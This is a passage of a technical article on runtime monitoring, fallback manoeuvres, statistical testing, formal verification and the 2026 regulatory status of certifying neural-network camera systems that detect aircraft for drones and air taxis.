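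The standard's main example is a ground collision avoidance system of the kind that the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters, with the pilot as the untrusted function. The system takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and returns it once the flight path is clear. It can wait that long because it has a map of the ground. A camera monitor has no map of silent intruders, so it must act on poor viewing conditions alone, long before it detects any danger.

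ASTM allows such a system to operate only where the monitor can detect misbehaviour and the recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Recovery is manageable for a drone that can land, but detection is harder to demonstrate when the best combination in the runway study missed half of the faulty images. The monitor itself must also be assured, which favours simple rules, such as a limit on the sun's angle, over a second neural network.

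The standard also recommends an acceptable false alarm rate and warns against frequent switching back and forth. To avoid this switching, a monitor might, for example, trip when visibility falls below 4 km and return control only once visibility has stayed above 5 km for a minute.

### What each fallback costs

Slowing down gains a little time. If haze has cut the tracking range to 400 m, a 60-knot drone meeting a 110-knot aircraft head-on has 4.6 seconds to avoid it. At 20 knots the drone has 6.0 seconds, but it also takes longer to move out of the way, and more aircraft can catch it from behind. A winged drone may not be able to fly that slowly.

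Climbing can lift a drone out of shallow fog, but it is often the wrong choice because it puts more of the other aircraft below the horizon, where detectors do worse. To see them against the sky, the drone has to descend, which brings it closer to wires, cranes and people.

Holding in one place means the drone adds no speed of its own to the approach, and it suits a short problem such as a passing shower. But it uses up the battery, which haze can easily outlast, and leaves the drone in the same airspace with the same poor view.

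Landing removes the risk of a mid-air collision, but it ends the flight and the drone must find clear ground. Darkness or a dirty lens badly impairs the camera's search for that ground. Haze hardly affects it, since an object 30 m below keeps 96% of its brightness difference from the ground even when visibility is 3 km. Choosing landing sites before the flight reduces the dependence on the camera, although a site may since have been blocked, for example by a parked car.

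A remote pilot can help if they have radar, radio or a weather report. If they have only the drone's video, they see the same poor image, usually compressed and delayed. Workload is also a problem. If one person supervises 20 drones and each drone's monitor is alerting 5.9% of the time, an average of 1.2 drones will need attention at any moment. In widespread haze, all 20 might need it at once.

### Whether the switch comes early enough

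If an intruder is already close, recognising that the cameras are unreliable usually doesn't leave enough time to avoid it. At a closing speed of 87 m/s, an aircraft 700 m away is eight seconds from impact. No time is left if the monitor needs three seconds of images to rule out a false alarm, the switch takes one second and a 100 ft descent takes four. The drone also doesn't know where the intruder is, so the descent could as easily cause a collision as prevent one.

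The fallback is useful mainly because it shortens the time the drone flies without reliable cameras. If the drone takes one minute to reach a landing site and touch down, and it meets a crewed aircraft once in four days of flying, the chance of meeting one in that minute is about 1 in 5,800. Where it meets one every hour, the chance rises to 1 in 60, which makes a minute too long.

The drone can often act before its cameras become unreliable. It can calculate before take-off when sunset and glare will occur, and it can detect a fog bank in flight when landmarks ahead disappear. At 60 knots, a drone that detects the fog from 1 km away has 32 seconds to turn back. A raindrop can hit the lens without warning, so the drone needs another sensor already running to cover that part of the view.

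## Making the case for certification

An aviation authority approves equipment based on an argument that it will be safe enough in service, with evidence for each step. Engineers have made that argument for ordinary avionics software in much the same way since the 1980s. The same approach does not work for a trained network, and as of December 2026 most of the documents meant to fix this are still drafts. Test encounters can provide part of the missing evidence, as long as the aircraft does not depend on the camera alone.

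### Why the usual software standard does not fit

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA issued in 2011. A developer works out the worst possible effect of a software failure and assigns a matching design assurance level (DAL). Level A is for failures that could destroy the aircraft, and level B is for those that could kill or seriously injure a few people. Level C is for failures that greatly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, D is for minor failures, and E is for those with no effect on safety. The authority expects more evidence for the more serious levels.

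Much of that evidence is traceability. Developers break each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code for it, and every line of code must trace back to a requirement. Testers write tests from the requirements and record which lines those tests run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. If a line never runs, either a test is missing or the line does something not in the requirements.

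A neural network passes these checks whether or not it detects aircraft reliably. Its code is a short loop that multiplies, adds and compares, and processing a single image of empty sky runs nearly every line. Detecting a pale aircraft over stubble depends on millions of weights, and nobody can trace any one of them to the requirement "detect a Cessna 172 at 1,000 m against farmland". Retraining changes the weights and can change all of the detector's behaviour without altering the code.

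The requirement is also a problem, because "detect aircraft" cannot be broken down into rules about pixels. That is why engineers train a network for the task, and why abandoning learned vision is unattractive. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility as an example of a task that conventional engineering cannot readily solve.

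The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. Its first publication, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, is a gap analysis that explains why the existing standards cannot be reliably used. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, describes AI systems as "fundamentally non-deterministic", which is misleading for this kind of detector. Once the weights are frozen after training, the same image gives the same boxes, apart from tiny rounding differences on some chips. The difficulty is that nobody can predict the detector's output for a new image without running the detector on it.

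Authorities have accepted decision logic that no engineer wrote by hand. The ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems derives its alerts by optimising over a statistical model of encounters, and Katz and colleagues report that it is now an international standard. The logic uses only a few numbers, such as relative height and time to closest approach, so testers can step through the whole range of each. That is not practical for a vision system such as AirTrack, whose images have five million pixels each.

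DO-178C still applies to the loop itself, the camera software and the monitor. What it leaves uncovered is the data and the training.

### Learning assurance, step by step

Learning assurance is the documented process meant to cover learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds vision systems for aircraft. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

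**Operational design domain.** The developer states the operating conditions in measurable terms, such as the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon, visibility of at least 5 km by the 2% convention, and backgrounds of sky, farmland and built-up ground. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) stresses that this domain is also the framework for selecting and collecting the data.

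A developer should not add "apparent contrast of at least 0.05" to the drone's operating conditions, because the operator can keep the drone on the ground in haze but cannot choose an intruder's colour. Anyone calculating the risk ratio therefore has to count every intruder fainter than 0.05 in permitted weather as a miss.

**Data requirements.** These take over part of the role that detailed requirements play for code. For low contrast and clutter they might look like this:

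| Property | Example requirement for the test data |
|---|---|
| Contrast | 300 encounters in each of three bands: 0.05 to 0.10, 0.10 to 0.20, and above 0.20 |
| Direction of contrast | Half the aircraft darker than the background, half paler |
| Background | Each band divided equally among sky, farmland and built-up ground |
| Clutter | 200 hours over farmland and towns with no other aircraft in view |
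| Independence | At most five encounters from one day at one site, and no site shared with the training data |
| Labels | A separate position record for every intruder, and contrast measured on the aircraft's own pixels |

Data must be complete and representative, and those two aims conflict. Complete data cover every part of the domain, while representative data match how often each part occurs. If 1% of encounters involve a faint aircraft over farmland, a representative set of 10,000 encounters contains only 100 of them. The developer can collect 1,000 such encounters instead and give each a tenth of the weight in the overall score. EASA funded a two-year project, MLEAP, that assembled methods for checking both properties and finding corner cases, but the developer still has to decide which conditions to check.

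Before training starts, the developer records the network's design, the penalty formula and the rule for choosing among finished networks. The developer also records each run's data version and random seed so that another team can repeat it. The developer then compares results on training data and unseen data for each slice, because an average over all slices could hide memorisation. For example, if recall for the faintest band over farmland is 0.90 on the training data and 0.60 on new sites, the network has partly memorised its examples.

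Developers often convert a network's numbers to 8 bits so that it runs faster on a small onboard computer. If a layer's strongest response is 10 and the format has 127 steps above zero, each step is about 0.08, and a response of 0.03 rounds to zero. The converted network may therefore miss faint targets while still easily detecting strong ones. The original and converted networks should be compared on the faintest band, because overall mAP might hardly change.

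To verify the converted network, testers run it on the aircraft's own computer, first against each requirement and then in closed-loop tests. People who did not train the network check that the data met its requirements and that no test encounter leaked into training. This independent check completes the inner part of the W-shaped development process.

Once the system is in service, the operator keeps images of near misses, false alarms, and aircraft that were broadcasting their position and that the camera should have detected. These images show whether the operator's aircraft meets more haze or clutter than the developer assumed. If it does, the developer must revise the data requirements and retrain the model, or the operator must limit flights to a narrower range of conditions.

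Following every step does not prove that the detector is good, because a developer can document poor data perfectly. DO-178C likewise sets how carefully people must work but gives no probability that the software will fail. However, conventional code that meets its requirements is not expected to fail at all, whereas a network misses some targets even when everyone has done the job properly. The probability that it will miss a target therefore has to come from tests.

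### What is in force in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classes many safety components as high-risk and sets binding requirements for them on data, testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements don't apply directly to aviation products, but Article 108 obliges the European Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules. A detector's developer will therefore deal with EASA rather than a separate AI regulator.

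EASA responded in November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA's specifications normally describe an accepted way to comply and are not laws themselves. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses. EASA also plans a second proposal to adapt the general text to each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gives 2026 as the planned date, but the second proposal had not appeared by September.

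The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, also leaves out the aircraft that need it most. EASA sorts applications into three levels. Level 1 applications assist a person, level 2 applications work with a person, and level 3 is advanced automation, where the person may be far away or absent. The proposal covers only levels 1 and 2, as does Issue 2 (2024) of EASA's concept paper on machine learning. A drone that detects and avoids an intruder by itself is at level 3. EASA (2026) first addressed that level in a proposed Issue 3, which was open for comment until 12 August.

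ARP6983, the international standard that EUROCAE will publish as ED-324, is late. Slides that SAE and EUROCAE (2025) presented at an FAA technical meeting gave a target of June 2026, but at the end of October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December. That date may only mean "some time in 2026", because the same page gives 31 December 2024 for a report that the committee's slides date to 12 December.

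ED-324 covers the development and assurance of airborne and ground equipment built with machine learning. The committee opened the draft for comment in August 2025. A document on use cases has been delayed from mid-2026 to June 2027, and one on reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, is due the same month. The main standard covers supervised detectors, but certification of a network that learned its avoidance manoeuvres in simulation may have to wait for the reinforcement learning document.

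In the United States, the FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It separates "learned" systems, which do not change in service, from "learning" ones, which do, and favours starting with low-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan and sets no requirements. AIN (2025) describes it and EASA's concept paper as signs that regulators and industry increasingly agree on how to add AI assurance to the existing process.

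FAA (2025) published Part 108, the proposed US rule for drones flying beyond their operator's sight, on 7 August 2025. According to FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), drones would have to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position, but only in Class B and C airspace, which surrounds busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would usually have to give way to the drone, unless it is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.

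Pilots would often be unable to carry out that duty, since ASSURE found that they typically cannot see a small drone. The proposal would also require drones to detect aircraft where the ground is most cluttered, although a low-flying drone would see many of those aircraft against the sky.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed the right-of-way proposal. Some commenters thought that detect and avoid would be too expensive and had not shown enough safety value. Others wanted every low-flying crewed aircraft to carry a broadcasting device, which would leave much less for cameras to do. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B below 500 ft but did not propose it because of the cost. It reopened the comment period on these points for 14 days in January 2026.

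A senior transport official said in July that the final rule would stay close to the published text, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The rule was still under White House review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a camera that steers an autonomous aircraft |
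|---|---|---|
| Existing airworthiness rules | Binding | Where they apply, the whole system must meet its safety targets, whatever technology it uses |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Works through future aviation rules |
| DO-178C | Published standard that both authorities accept | Covers the code but not the training |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | Covers levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Draft guidance | Adds level 3 |
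| NPA 2025-07 | Draft specifications | Covers levels 1 and 2 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft standard at the end of October | Will cover data, training and verification |
| FAA roadmap | Plan | No requirements |
| Part 108 | Proposed rule | Would require detection of silent aircraft only in some places |

An applicant today therefore has to agree with the authority, project by project, on what evidence will be enough.

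### How many encounters the argument needs

Suppose a detector must fail in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent encounters without a failure is:

(1 − p)^n

If a vision system fails in a proportion p of encounters, the probability that it gets through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, this probability falls to 5% at n = 2,995, so about 3,000 encounters without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.001 at 95% confidence. For small p, the required number is about 3/p. If the system fails once, the required total for p = 0.001 rises to about 4,740.

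The detector has to be far better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in 3,000, it will complete 3,000 encounters without a failure only 37% of the time. For a 90% chance, it needs a true rate of about one in 28,000. Strictly, the result applies only to the set of weights that was tested. A developer who retrains the network to fix a failure has a new detector, and can reuse the old evidence only by showing that the change did not make the detector worse elsewhere.

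For a failure that could destroy an airliner, the usual limit is one per billion flight hours, and supporting that figure by testing takes about three billion hours without a failure. Katz and colleagues put the world's jet airliner flying at just over 75 million hours a year, so the test would take the whole fleet about 40 years. Simulation can supply the hours, but the claim then depends on how realistic the simulated haze and scenery are.

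No sensible design requires that much of a camera. Other layers reduce how often safety depends on the camera and how serious a miss is. The example below is for a small drone. The encounter rate is the highest assumed in F3442, the 0.30 is the standard's limit for silent intruders, and the last step uses Underhill and colleagues' upper figure of one in 1,000. The second and third steps are invented.

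| Step | Assumption | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| The drone meets a crewed aircraft | Once in four days of flying | Once in 96 hours |
| The two would come dangerously close if nobody acted | 1 encounter in 10 | Once in 960 hours |
| Flight planning has not already prevented it | 1 in 5 | Once in 4,800 hours |
| The avoidance system fails | Risk ratio of 0.30 | Once in 16,000 hours |
| The near mid-air collision becomes a real one | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 16 million hours |

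Only the failure probability of 0.30 depends on the detector, the tracker and the manoeuvre. A company can fly enough encounters to test it, since at most 22 failures in 100 independent encounters would support a probability no higher than 0.30 at 95% confidence.

This relief depends on several assumptions. Planning mostly separates the drone from aircraft whose positions or intentions somebody knows, while the camera is meant to detect the rest. If planning does nothing against silent aircraft, the last figure drops from once in 16 million hours to once in 3.2 million. Multiplying the steps also assumes that they fail independently, but the same haze may impair several sensors at once. The last step also helps an air taxi much less, because the 2.5% that Underhill and colleagues give for two crewed aircraft would reduce the 16 million hours to 640,000.

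An overall failure rate, like overall recall, depends on the mix of encounters. Suppose a detector misses half of the intruders over farmland in haze and detects all others. If such encounters make up 0.1% of the total, the overall failure rate is one in 2,000, which meets a limit of one in 1,000. In a misty valley where they make up 20%, the rate is one in ten.

Random sampling is impractical for testing a condition that occurs about once in 1,000 encounters, because collecting 3,000 examples would take about three million encounters. Testers have to seek the condition out, for example by flying over farmland on hazy days. They may also need fewer than 3,000 examples. If a condition makes up 1% of encounters and the system fails in one of every 100 of those, it adds only one failure per 10,000 encounters to the total. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than one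 in 100 takes 299 encounters without a failure. The operator then has to keep checking that the condition still makes up about 1% of encounters.

### What a mathematical proof can cover

Test flights sample only a few thousand of the practically endless images an aircraft could encounter. Formal verification could cover more, because a proof can apply to every image in a defined set. Avionics developers already use such methods on ordinary code.

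The program carries a range of values, rather than a single value, through the network's layers. Suppose a neuron receives 0.5 and 0.2, multiplies them by 2 and −3, and adds the results to get 0.4. If each input may vary by 0.1 either way, the output can be anything from −0.1 to 0.9. If the whole range of the final score stays above the threshold, the detector cannot miss the target in any image in the set.

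The simplest set contains every image in which no pixel differs from a recorded image by more than a fixed amount. It works only for targets that contrast strongly with the background. In the earlier 8-bit example, a contrast of 0.04 was a difference of only about five brightness levels. If every pixel may change by three levels, the set includes an image in which the aircraft has brightened and the background has darkened by nearly three levels each, so the aircraft has disappeared. No detector could or should pass a test that requires it to find the aircraft in that image.

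Work on Boeing's TaxiNet network shows a way round this problem. TaxiNet uses images from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, which a controller then uses to steer. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues studied a small version that used 8 by 16 pixel images from a flight simulator. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce these images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing other variation in the scene.

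Joining the generator to the controller produced a system with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, few enough for existing tools to analyse. The researchers proved that, for every picture the generator can produce, the controller would keep the simulated aircraft on the pavement and bring it towards the centre. Those pictures may not include a real one with a puddle, a shadow or a patch of fog. The researchers separately measured how many plausible pictures the generator could reproduce, but that measure is a statistical estimate, so the case for the real aircraft's safety again depends on sampling.

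The ForMuLA report, published by EASA and Collins Aerospace in 2023, applied formal methods within learning assurance to a network that estimates a bearing's remaining life from sensor readings, not images. The researchers checked that small disturbances in the readings change the estimate only slightly, and that signs of greater wear do not increase it. They could write both properties as inequalities because each input has a physical meaning. A single pixel has no such meaning, so a property like "more like an aircraft" cannot be written as an inequality in the same way.

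A developer can define some hazy images exactly. If the distance for every pixel in a recorded scene is known, visibility is the only unknown in the haze formula, and a program could in principle check every value from 5 to 10 km. That check would cover only one field, one aircraft and perfectly even haze. No formula covers every hazy scene, which would include all landscapes, sun positions and kinds of patchy mist. A trained image generator could replace the formula, but the proof would then omit any haze missing from the training images.

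Image size also makes it harder to prove properties of the vision network, since one AirTrack image has 39,000 times as many pixels as a TaxiNet image. For now, developers will get more from proofs about the controller and the monitor, which work with only a few numbers.

### Daedalean's projects and approvals to date

Daedalean has taken learned vision furthest towards a certificate. Its first project with EASA, in 2019 and 2020, used landing guidance as the example and produced the W-shaped process. The second lasted ten months, ended in May 2021 and used a camera that finds other aircraft as its example. According to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, it developed learning assurance further as an addition to the traditional process. In a separate project with the FAA, Daedalean studied whether runway detection by a neural network could back up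 satellite navigation during landing, and whether the W-shaped process could inform future certification policy.

Daedalean developed the resulting product, PilotEye, with the avionics maker Avidyne for fixed-wing aircraft. It alerts the pilot to drones, gliders and other traffic that may not carry a transponder. In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, the approval for modifying an existing aircraft type, and EASA was to validate it in parallel (Daedalean, *Behind the Scenes*). Daedalean has also applied to EASA for approval of a helicopter version called Ailumina Vista. The company told AIN (2025) that both authorities were willing to treat the process as a test case for machine learning.

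Both products are to meet level C. That suits an aid for a pilot who is still looking out the window, because a missed aircraft leaves the pilot no worse off than without the aid, apart from any false sense of security. If the same network were an air taxi's only means of avoiding other aircraft, a miss could kill everyone on board, and the safety assessment would point to level A. A certificate for PilotEye would show that an authority can accept learning assurance, but it would not carry over to an aircraft without a pilot.

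The expected certification dates have kept moving. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected EASA to approve first a system that warns of runway overruns and then one that detects traffic, both possibly within 12 months. In October 2025, AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. EASA's AI programme manager then thought a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. It appears that no such approval has been announced, five years after Avidyne applied.

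Drones with onboard detection already fly commercially because an authority can approve an operation without certifying the detector. In May 2024, the FAA allowed Amazon to fly drones beyond their operators' sight after the company demonstrated its detect-and-avoid system against real airplanes, helicopters and a hot-air balloon. Such an approval can depend on the route, the height, the population below and the ground procedures as well as the software. It does not give the detector a published assurance level, and outsiders cannot see how well the system detects a faint aircraft over farmland.
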